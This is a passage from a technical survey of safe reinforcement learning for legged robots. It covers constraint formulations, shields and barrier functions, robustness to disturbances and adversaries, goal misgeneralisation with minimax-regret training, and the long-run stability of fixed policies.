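In this example, the policy meets the collision limit on average over many rounds, but individual versions of it can exceed the limit. If the developers freeze the network in a round when it always takes the lobby, the working robot will have twice the permitted number of collisions. Damping the changes in $\lambda$ makes the swings smaller, and Ramirez and colleagues needed it to solve a test problem that no fixed penalty could solve. The penalty $\lambda$ also depends on the simulator. Nothing adjusts it after training, so a robot that has learned to act as if each collision carried a penalty of 20 would take the lobby in the building where the shortcut is worth 0.3. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may not hold on new data.

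### Averages, probabilities and single steps

A budget of 0.01 collisions per episode sounds strict, but it permits about 100 collisions in 10,000 episodes. A robot that takes the lobby shortcut on every delivery stays within it. The budget also ignores how the collisions are distributed. Suppose that, in 10,000 episodes, robot A has one collision in each of 100 episodes, while robot B has ten collisions in each of ten episodes:

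| What the constraint limits | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per episode | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of any collision in an episode | 1% | 0.1% |
| Tail risk: average collisions in the worst 0.1% of episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Every step: no collision at any time | Broken | Broken |

A limit on the average does not distinguish between the robots. A limit on the probability favours robot B, because an episode with ten collisions counts no more than an episode with one. A limit on tail risk favours robot A, and a limit on every step rules out both.

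*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. According to the survey, limits on expected cost are popular partly because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward, which suits Lagrangian methods. Stricter formulations require the total cost of an episode, or the cost of each step, to stay below a threshold with probability 1.

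An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting average damage. Each time the agent moves left, it earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Moving right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy moves left five times and then stops. If damage must be at most 5 on average, a policy that moves left with probability 5/6 each time is also optimal, because it earns the same average reward, but it does more than 10 units of damage in about 13% of episodes.

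Another version limits the share of time a robot can spend in violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) used this version for a two-legged robot called Bolt, before the policy was transferred from simulation to the real robot. On a three-minute delivery, a 1% limit would allow 1.8 seconds of violation.

Algorithms have difficulty with limits on the probability of a violation, so developers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This is a cautious substitute, since the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them. But discounting can spoil it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what remains of a nominal limit $\delta$ on the probability of a violation in an episode of $n$ steps:

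$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \frac{\delta}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{-k}$$

The Go1's discount factor is 0.99 and a ten-second episode has 500 steps, so violations near the end hardly count. A nominal 1% limit on the probability of a violation therefore guarantees only that the probability stays below about 30%. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained with discounted costs. When they used the probability itself, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse.

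### Shields and barrier functions

Developers can also enforce a constraint from outside the policy. A separate program checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

One such program is a shield, which relies on a finite model of the building and a rule in temporal logic. Manganaris and colleagues describe how software can translate such a rule into an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a sequence of events and determines whether it satisfies the rule. To build a shield, software works backwards from the forbidden situations, marking every situation in which people or doors could force a violation whatever the robot did next, until it finds no more. The shield then lets the policy choose any action that avoids the marked situations.

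Suppose the robot must never be in the conference room while people are using the room. People could walk in while the robot is crossing the empty room, and it might not get out in time. The shield therefore has to keep the robot out of the empty room too, unless the developers can assume that the robot will have some warning before people arrive, such as from a booking system that people actually use.

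Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous movement. Designers choose a function $h(q)$ of the robot's position $q$ that is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe, such as its distance from the nearest person minus a margin. The robot stays safe if its velocity $v$ always satisfies

$$\dot{h}(q, v) \ge -\alpha\, h(q)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary of the safe region, but only ever more slowly. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, treat the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so $\dot{h} = \nabla h \cdot v$. If the policy proposes a velocity that breaks the inequality, the smallest sufficient correction is

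$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\, \nabla h$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 per second and the robot is 0.5 metres from the margin around someone who is standing still. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second, so if the policy outputs 1.5, the filter reduces it to 1. At 0.1 metres, the maximum is 0.2 metres per second. The filter leaves sideways movement unchanged, so the robot can still walk past.

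Shields and barrier functions require different knowledge of the dynamics. A shield needs a list of everything that could follow each action, including what people might do, but no probabilities. Such a list can be written for rooms and doors but not for twelve joints moving continuously. A barrier function needs a formula for how the action changes $h$. The point model provides one, but a real quadruped takes time to slow down, so a proof about the point does not automatically apply to the robot. Both methods also require the positions of the people. Yang and colleagues prefer to run their filter only in training because sensors on a real robot are noisy. They write $h$ by hand, whereas other researchers train networks to supply such functions, and the learned functions then need checking.

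### When no safe action remains

Suppose the person is now walking towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second. At 0.5 metres from the margin, the robot may approach at only 0.2 metres per second. At 0.1 metres, it has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If a wall is behind it, no available velocity satisfies the inequality. Strictly speaking, $h$ is then not a control barrier function, because the definition requires a suitable action to exist in every position.

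Developers need a fallback for moments when no available action is safe. The robot could brake or lower its body, which might make a collision less severe but does not make the situation safe. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) mentions earlier work in which researchers trained a separate recovery policy alongside the walking policy. A shield identifies these situations in advance and keeps the robot out of them, but only if its model holds. If the model assumes that people walk, someone who runs may still leave the robot with no safe action.

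A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles, with a filter that corrected its actions, a safety reward that penalised actions needing correction, both, or neither. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal in 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
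| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. It had probably learned little about avoiding obstacles, since the filter had always done this for it. The safety reward alone worked nearly as well as the reward and filter together, although the gap grew to about four percentage points when the researchers added random disturbances.

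Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with both the filter and the safety reward. Running without the filter, the real robot avoided obstacles even when the commanded velocity would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. These results are encouraging, but the simulated agent's 7.3% failure rate without the filter is far too high for a robot that must not bump into people.

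### Whether a robot can learn what it must never do

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to develop perception, memory and even social intelligence. Vacslav Glukhov disagrees in *Reward Is Not Enough*, pointing out that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. He finds it absurd to hope that a robot could learn through trial and error not to kill, so it must know beforehand what it must not do. People therefore have to impose prohibitions from outside and check them again whenever a toddler or a new pet joins the household.

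Glukhov's argument assumes that a robot can discover that an act is harmful only by doing it in the real world. There are at least four ways around this:

- **Simulation.** The robot can knock over simulated people without hurting anyone. This works to the extent that the simulator contains the right dangers, and a simulator without toddlers gives no lessons about toddlers.
- **Offline data.** The robot can learn from recordings of other machines' accidents and near misses. Serious accidents are rare in such recordings, and someone has to mark which outcomes were bad.
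- **Human intervention.** A supervisor can stop the robot just before it does harm, and the robot can treat the interruption as a cost. The supervisor has to notice the danger in time.
- **Prior models.** A network that has learned from text and images may already predict that a toddler will fall if pushed. Developers still have to attach a cost or a prohibition to that outcome.

All four can spare people most of the harm, but people still have to decide what counts as harm. Glukhov is right that this knowledge comes from outside the robot's task. But the robot does not need a complete set of prohibitions before it starts to learn, as long as it makes its first mistakes where they do no harm.

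The problem is harder when a robot has to learn in the real world. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional RL assumes an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, but this is false when an accident is irreversible. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore studies constraints that must hold with probability 1 even during training.

Some failures come with a warning that the robot can learn from. A walking robot usually tilts before it falls, for example. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, use this in a method that changes the reward weights as the robot approaches a limit. With a single constraint, an estimated tilt $p$ and a threshold $\tau$, the weights are

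$$w_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{p^2}{\tau^2},\ 1\right), \qquad w_{\text{tilt}} = 1 - w_{\text{speed}}$$

At half the permitted tilt, speed still has 75% of the weight. At the threshold, speed has no weight, so the robot learns only to tilt less. The estimate of $p$ includes a margin for random variation between trials. A Lagrangian multiplier, by contrast, can need many updates to rise from zero, and the robot may break the constraint in the meantime.

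In five trials of nearly an hour each, a real 60-kilogram quadruped learned to walk from scratch without falling. It kept its tilt below about 10 degrees and reached 0.3 metres per second. In simulation, the same method broke the tilt limit once in 50,000 time steps. A carefully chosen fixed penalty led to three violations in 25,000 steps, and an older constrained method led to none, but both produced walks about half as fast. Earlier constrained methods for quadrupeds had roughly 300 to 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes, although in different set-ups.

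The engineers set the threshold beforehand, as Glukhov would expect. They also attached the robot to slack safety ropes and turned it around when it reached the edge of the test area. The method requires the robot's movements to change gradually, and it did not reliably keep a simulated one-legged hopper from falling. It covers only quantities that the robot can sense in its own body and does not yet cover the robot's distance from a person.

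### How often recent robots break their constraints

Developers record violations even when a robot trains in simulation, because the violations show whether a method keeps to its limits while the policy changes. Mestres and colleagues recorded them for the G1 humanoid and a small drone. Their method in effect applies the barrier inequality to the network's weights instead of the robot's position. From the changes that do not let the expected cost approach its limit too quickly, each update uses the one closest to the change that would improve the reward most.

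The method produced a smaller share of training episodes with at least one constraint violation than ordinary PPO did in walking, squatting and crawling. It also produced a smaller share than two established constrained methods in squatting, the task on which they were compared. Its reward for squatting was higher than that of constrained policy optimisation and about the same as that of a Lagrangian version of PPO. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe and successful, so the method's main advantage was that it didn't require a search for that penalty. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable. The policies ran on the real humanoid and the real drone without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles that moved towards it.

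Mestres and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, violations stay within a calculable margin throughout training, but they say their experiments did not meet all the theorem's assumptions. One assumption requires the number of episodes per update to grow with the size of the network. Suppose each component of the estimated gradient can be as large as 1, the tolerated error is 0.1, and the estimates may fail with a probability of 0.001 per update. A network the size of the Go1's would then need nearly 800 million episodes per update. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the low violation rates found in the experiments.

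Constrained training has been demonstrated more often on quadrupeds than on humanoids. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) calls using it on humanoid hardware an open challenge. The paper's policy was trained with a limit on jerky movement at every step, and it controlled a real G1 humanoid walking across varied terrain.

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a quadruped with an arm to reach target positions on a simulated Moon. They enforce constraints by cutting the robot's reward. A violation multiplies the present reward by $1 - p$ and also reduces future rewards, where $p$ is 1 for hard constraints and smaller for soft ones. If the reward is negative, the robot can gain by breaking a constraint. With $p = 0.5$, for example, a reward of −2 becomes −1.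 The researchers therefore rewrote all penalties as positive rewards for good behaviour.

They tested the policy in 5,000 simulated episodes of ten seconds each on easy terrain. It never broke a hard constraint, which meant that it never fell, touched the ground with anything but its feet or hit something too hard. The results for three of the soft constraints, compared with a policy trained with only the hard ones, were as follows:

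| Soft constraint | Time in violation, all constraints | Time in violation, hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joints too far from the default pose | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed above 0.25 metres per second | 11.58% | 22.66% |

These figures measure how long the robot exceeded a limit, but not by how much. On the hardest hills, the robot exceeded the speed limit 15.14% of the time. It had ten seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away, so it had to move at the limit the whole time to reach the farthest ones. It often exceeded the limit to get there. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard this as the intended effect of a soft constraint. For a speed limit near people, the delivery robot's developers would need a hard constraint, and would have to accept that some parcels arrive late.

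## Robustness of skills and robustness of goals

A policy that stayed within every limit in the simulator may still violate them on a freshly mopped floor. Whether it does depends on its robustness, which is always relative to a particular set of changes. For example, a delivery robot might cope with a 3-kilogram parcel but fall over under a 15-kilogram one.

### Robust to what

Four kinds of change matter for the delivery robot:

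- Sensor noise: the observation differs from the true state, usually by no more than some fixed amount.
- Altered dynamics: the same action has different effects because the floor is wet, the parcel is heavy or a motor has worn out.
- New surroundings: the robot meets rooms, doors or lighting that training did not include.
- An adversary: a person or a program picks the disturbances, step by step, to make the robot fail.

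The robust Markov decision process turns this into an objective. It replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with a collection $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose the robot can walk fast or carefully, and 5% of floors are wet:

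| Gait | Return on dry floors | Return on wet floors | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Careful | 7 | 6 | 6.95 | 6 |

Training on the average produces the fast gait, while the robust objective produces the careful one, which is slower on every dry floor. The robust objective's result also depends heavily on what the developers put into $\mathcal{U}$. If they add a floor of sheet ice on which neither gait earns any reward, both worst cases are 0 and the two gaits score the same.

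A robot can fail in two ways when its surroundings change. It may lose skill, for example by slipping on a wet floor. Or it may stay competent but pursue a goal other than the intended one, for example by walking perfectly through a building with unfamiliar doors and delivering the parcel to the wrong room. This second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the division to Langosco and colleagues (2022), who distinguished how competently an agent reaches its targets from whether they are the right targets. The reward drops in both cases, so developers have to look at what the robot did to tell which failure occurred.

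### From the simulator to the real floor

A simulator always gets some of the physics wrong, and a policy can come to rely on those mistakes. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had significant trouble moving their policy to the real Go1 until they added a neural-network model of the robot's motors to the simulator. They also used domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many slightly different versions of the simulated world. They varied the friction under the feet, for example, between 0.4 and 1.1. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), about a legged robot that explores mazes, lists many more randomised quantities, including foot size, gravity, motor strength, delays of up to 60 milliseconds in the terrain readings, and errors of up to 20 centimetres in the robot's estimate of its own position.

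If $\xi$ stands for these quantities and $p$ for the distribution they come from, domain randomisation maximises an average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

The hope is that the real world will be, for the policy, like another sample from $p$. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), ranges that are too narrow may exclude real-world conditions, while ranges that are too broad can make the policy overly cautious or the problem too hard to learn.

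Which quantities vary during training also matters. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid that walks using a camera was tested under altered lighting and camera conditions. It succeeded in 41% of tests when training had varied neither, 48% when training had varied only the camera, 87% when it had varied only the lighting, and 90% when it had varied both.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, measured what happens outside the ranges. Their robot is a two-legged machine with point feet that weighs about 19 kilograms. They loaded it with another 15 kilograms, and in a separate test made the floor slippery. The narrow training range covered at most 3 kilograms of extra load and friction no lower than 0.4, while the wide range covered both test conditions. In simulation, the success rates were as follows:

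| Method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation, with a policy that infers conditions from its recent movements | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| Simulator refitted to data from the new conditions | 96.0% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The policy trained with wide randomisation scored zeros because the researchers wanted upright walking and it walked in a deep crouch, on its knees. This gait kept it stable across its huge training range, but they counted it as failure. The refitted simulator failed on the slippery floor because its friction estimate was 0.89, when the true value was 0.25.

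Dai and colleagues' method adapts the policy to one new condition at a time. They record about 30 minutes of movement under that condition, use the recordings to update a neural network that predicts how the robot will move, and then continue training the policy using its predictions. The recordings come from 20 policies. When they used data from only one policy, the network predicted that a new policy would walk steadily, but it collapsed immediately.

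On the real robot, the narrowly randomised policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. The trials were few, and the paper reports no real-world trials of the other methods. An office robot would also have to move around for half an hour under each new condition to collect the data it needs to adapt, and Dai and colleagues leave how to do this safely to future work.

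Randomising the simulator's parameters during training does not prepare a policy for values outside the chosen ranges, or for effects that no parameter describes. It also does little to prepare the policy for rare conditions, because they barely affect the average return that training maximises. Simple forms of randomisation are unlikely to produce a series of small disturbances at the moments when they do the most harm.

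### Searching for the worst moments

To find such runs, researchers train a second agent that is rewarded for making the first one fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to quadrupeds in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They first pushed a simulated robot with forces of up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests with random pushes did not make it fall once in 1,000 trials, whereas the trained adversary made it fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics who tried to make it fall using joysticks, three succeeded within their five minutes. Training another robot with random pushes of up to 100 newtons made it sturdier, but a trained adversary could still knock it over.

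The researchers then tested a much better controller, which had helped a team win a DARPA contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could give the robot commands of up to half a metre per second and distort its estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees. This was enough to topple the robot on flat ground in simulation, and the real robot also lost its balance. The attack failed when the tilt distortion was limited to 2 degrees. The real robot's tilt estimate can be wrong by almost 3 degrees on an ordinary indoor floor, so the errors were realistic in size, although natural errors are not timed to cause a fall. Within the researchers' limits, false commands, false tilt readings and small forces on the feet could not topple the robot individually, but any two together could.

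The researchers continued the controller's training with the adversary present 5% of the time. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple the robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and its accuracy in following commands hardly changed. But such retraining can protect against only a narrow range of attacks. After the simpler robot had trained against pushes from one side, a new adversary knocked it over with pushes from the other.

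Later studies confirm that policies remain fragile without such training. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a policy without adversarial training succeeded only 12% of the time at the highest level of command noise. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a simulated quadruped stayed safe in 16% of runs against a trained adversary, and in 38% with a safety filter that intervened only at the last moment.

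In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy under constant attack from an adversary during training learns to move timidly all the time and keeps its actual weaknesses. They penalize the adversary for each step at which it intervenes, so it learns to save its disturbances for moments when the robot is vulnerable.

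### What Go programs say about retraining

Researchers have run many more rounds of attack and defence in the board game Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. The adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary exploited KataGo's failure to detect that a ring-shaped group of its own stones was about to be captured, a mistake people can easily learn to avoid.

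Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns improving, and they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network. Then they trained fresh adversaries against each. "Search" is the number of times the program consults its network before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64:

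| Defence | Search | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into training its opponent. Most of the successful attacks were new variants of the ring that look much alike to people. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program can learn to resist any fixed attack with little computing power, but that this resistance does not carry over well to new attacks. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games won only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that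 training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

Retraining worked better for the DARPA quadruped than for KataGo. This may be because the robot's adversary controlled only a few numbers within tight limits, while a Go opponent can create an enormous variety of positions. Retraining the robot may also look more effective than it was because the search for new attacks was too short. One adversary's failure to find an attack does not show that none exists. A mathematical proof of robustness would cover every disturbance up to a given size.

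### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Better balance does not help a delivery robot that heads for the wrong room. It only makes the robot more likely to get there.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2022 with agents trained on simple video games. As *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, one agent learned to play CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting all the keys, including those they didn't need.

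Training allowed this because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same actions in the original levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the point formally in a lemma. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If a training method may produce any capable agent that is optimal in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. A delivery robot trained only in buildings where open doors lead to the address is in the same position.

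Developers can try to fix this by including some training buildings where open doors lead elsewhere. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough. But developers may not know which situations to include, and training may not correct a few failures in rare ones.

### When a small share of failures goes unpunished

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when this can happen. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the address, with a proxy goal, such as going through open doors. A level is one situation the agent can face, such as one building with one address. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal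 by more than a constant $C$.

Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after training. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Since training is never perfect, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Their first theorem covers training on a fixed distribution of levels, as in domain randomisation. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls short on the true goal by more than $\beta C$. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$ and therefore within the tolerance.

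Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery to the right address and 0 otherwise. In one training building in a thousand, the open doors lead to the wrong room, so $\alpha = 0.001$. Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and suppose that open doors mislead in 90% of real buildings:

| Policy | Average return in training | Loss in training | Average return in real buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the address | 1 | 0 | 1 |
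| Follows open doors | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The robot that follows doors loses only a tenth of the return that the tolerance allows. Developers who saw its average return of 99.9% would probably be pleased. The theorem shows only that the objective does not rule this robot out, not that training will produce it. Which policy training produces depends on what the network learns most easily.

Their second theorem concerns a different objective, based on regret. The regret of a policy in level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own:

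$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

An adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ that gives the policy the most regret, and training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

Against the robot that follows doors, the adversary would choose only buildings where the doors mislead, and the robot's regret would be 1, a hundred times the tolerance. Following the address gives zero regret in every building, so any policy within 0.01 of the optimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every building. Here, that means it delivers correctly at least 99% of the time. More generally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return on any distribution of the available levels, whatever the proxy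 is.

Just including more distinguishing buildings gives weaker protection. If the developers raised the share of these buildings to 5%, a robot that followed doors in a fifth of them would still lose only 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. The adversary would choose the buildings where the robot follows doors, and the robot's regret would be 1.

Regret also avoids the problem with the icy floor. If a building has no route to the address, every policy earns 0 there. An adversary that minimised the robot's return could always choose that building, and the robot would then learn nothing about doors. The regret in that building is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it.

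The result assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. If two buildings look identical to the robot but the address is on the left in one and on the right in the other, even the best policy has a regret of 0.5 in at least one building. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a version of the theorem for such cases, with a guarantee that is weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

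### Tests in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of small mazes with a simulated mouse. In the first, the cheese was usually in one corner, and the proxy was to go to that corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

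In the first and third sets of mazes, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until around 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the second set, 1% was enough to prevent this. The tolerance of 0.01 in the delivery example is therefore not unusually pessimistic.

Two regret-based methods trained the agent on levels chosen by an adversary. PLR stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them often, and ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, both methods avoided goal misgeneralisation with 1% of levels distinguishing, and some versions did so with fewer. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best return for each level, which they could compute because the mazes were small, it avoided misgeneralisation at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels in all three sets of mazes.

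Every version that had to estimate the best return still failed below some value of $\alpha$, because the adversary rarely or never came across a distinguishing level that it could store. When the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to levels could create them. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. This version treated the highest return that the agent had ever achieved in a level as the best possible return. Agents seldom scored well in the distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary avoided the levels that the agent needed.

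### Whether a robot's training can meet the conditions

The guarantee depends on two conditions. The agent must be able to train in distinguishing situations, and the reward must be correct there.

In a simulator, the delivery robot's developers can meet the first condition for anything they have modelled. They can easily shut a door or swap two room labels. But the adversary can only vary what the simulator contains. If lights are usually on in the corridors where recipients work, and the simulator treats every corridor as lit, training on regret won't teach the robot to ignore lights. In a real building, someone would have to rearrange the doors by hand, and nobody would let an adversary choose the worst situations with people around.

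Training with an adversary also has to work for bodies much more complicated than a mouse in a maze. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated quadrupeds, and counted how often each was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, across 20 combinations of robot and test. A traditional terrain curriculum met this standard 13 times, ACCEL met it 11 times, and domain randomisation over the full range of terrain never met it. PAIRED, which trains a network to generate levels with high regret, met it on only one of the five robots. On the Go1, success rates on unfamiliar terrain were 45.8% for the traditional curriculum, 45.1% for ACCEL, 37.3% for PAIRED and 30.2% for domain randomisation.

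These results are mixed, and they measure only whether the robot stayed upright and walked far enough. Nobody has yet shown in this benchmark that an adversary can correct a quadruped's goal. For the delivery robot, correcting the goal may be easier than improving the walking. The best possible return on rough ground is unknown, but the shortest route through a simulated floor plan is easy to compute, so the developers could give the adversary nearly exact regret for the choice of route.

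The second condition is harder to meet. If the recipient has moved from room 12 to room 30, the reward formula still rewards delivery to room 12. A robot that finds the recipient in room 30 then has high regret under the formula. The adversary would select such cases, and training on them would teach the robot to leave parcels in empty rooms. Minimax regret preserves the goal the developers wrote down, including its mistakes, and they are least likely to have checked that goal in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such situations, much as inverse reward design does.

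The developers could avoid this particular mistake by rewarding deliveries to the recipient's actual position, which is available in the simulator. The real robot would also need a way to detect that the recipient has moved, such as an up-to-date staff directory. Without it, the robot can't distinguish the two situations, and no training objective can make it deliver correctly in both.

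## What a fixed policy does over unlimited time

The delivery robot may work for years with its network frozen, although its developers have only tested it on single deliveries. Its limit behaviour in running time is what it does as it keeps running without end, with its weights fixed.

Each action changes what the robot observes next, and each observation determines the next action. The policy and the building therefore form a closed loop, which mathematicians can treat as a dynamical system. If the developers have removed the random variation from the policy and nothing else is random, the next state follows from the present one:

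$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k, \pi(x_k)\big)$$

### Where the loop can end up

Five terms describe the long run of such a loop. The definition of equilibrium follows *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026).

- **Equilibrium.** A state that the loop maps to itself, such as the robot standing still on its charging dock. The equilibrium is stable if a robot that starts nearby stays nearby, and asymptotically stable if it also returns.
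- **Limit cycle.** A sequence of states that repeats after a fixed period $T$, so that $x(t+T) = x(t)$. A steady trot is a limit cycle.
- **Region of attraction.** All the states from which the robot ends up at a particular equilibrium or cycle. A kick from which the robot recovers leaves it inside the region of its gait, and a harder kick can push it out.
- **Absorbing state.** A state that the robot never leaves, such as lying on its back.
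- **Stationary distribution.** If chance plays a part, a set of probabilities for the robot's possible states that stays the same from one step to the next. In many systems it also gives the share of time the robot spends in each state in the long run.

A learned limit cycle may differ a little from what the designers asked for. *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion* (2026) describes a one-legged hopping robot whose target was to hop 0.4 metres high at 1.5 metres per second. The robot reached that speed within two seconds and settled into a regular cycle, but each hop went slightly higher than the target.

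Suppose a robot leaves its dock with a probability of 0.2 in any minute and, when it is out, returns with a probability of 0.05. In the stationary distribution, it spends 20% of its time on the dock and 80% out, so departures and returns balance. Now suppose the robot also has a one in 10,000 chance, each minute it is out, of walking into a stairwell where nobody ever looks. The stairwell is an absorbing state, so in the long run the robot spends all its time there. It takes about nine days on average to get stuck, and a one-day trial has an 89% chance of missing the problem.

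### Proving that a loop settles

A Lyapunov function lets developers prove that a loop settles without following it forever. It resembles a distance from the equilibrium that shrinks at every step. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, give the conditions for an equilibrium at $x = 0$. A continuous function $V$ must satisfy

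$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < V(x) \ \text{ for all } x \neq 0$$

If such a function exists, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Let $x$ be the robot's distance from the middle of a corridor, measured once per stride, and suppose the policy halves it with each stride, so that $x' = 0.5x$. The function $V(x) = x^2$ is zero in the middle and positive everywhere else. After one stride,

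$$V(x') - V(x) = (0.5x)^2 - x^2 = -0.75x^2 < 0$$

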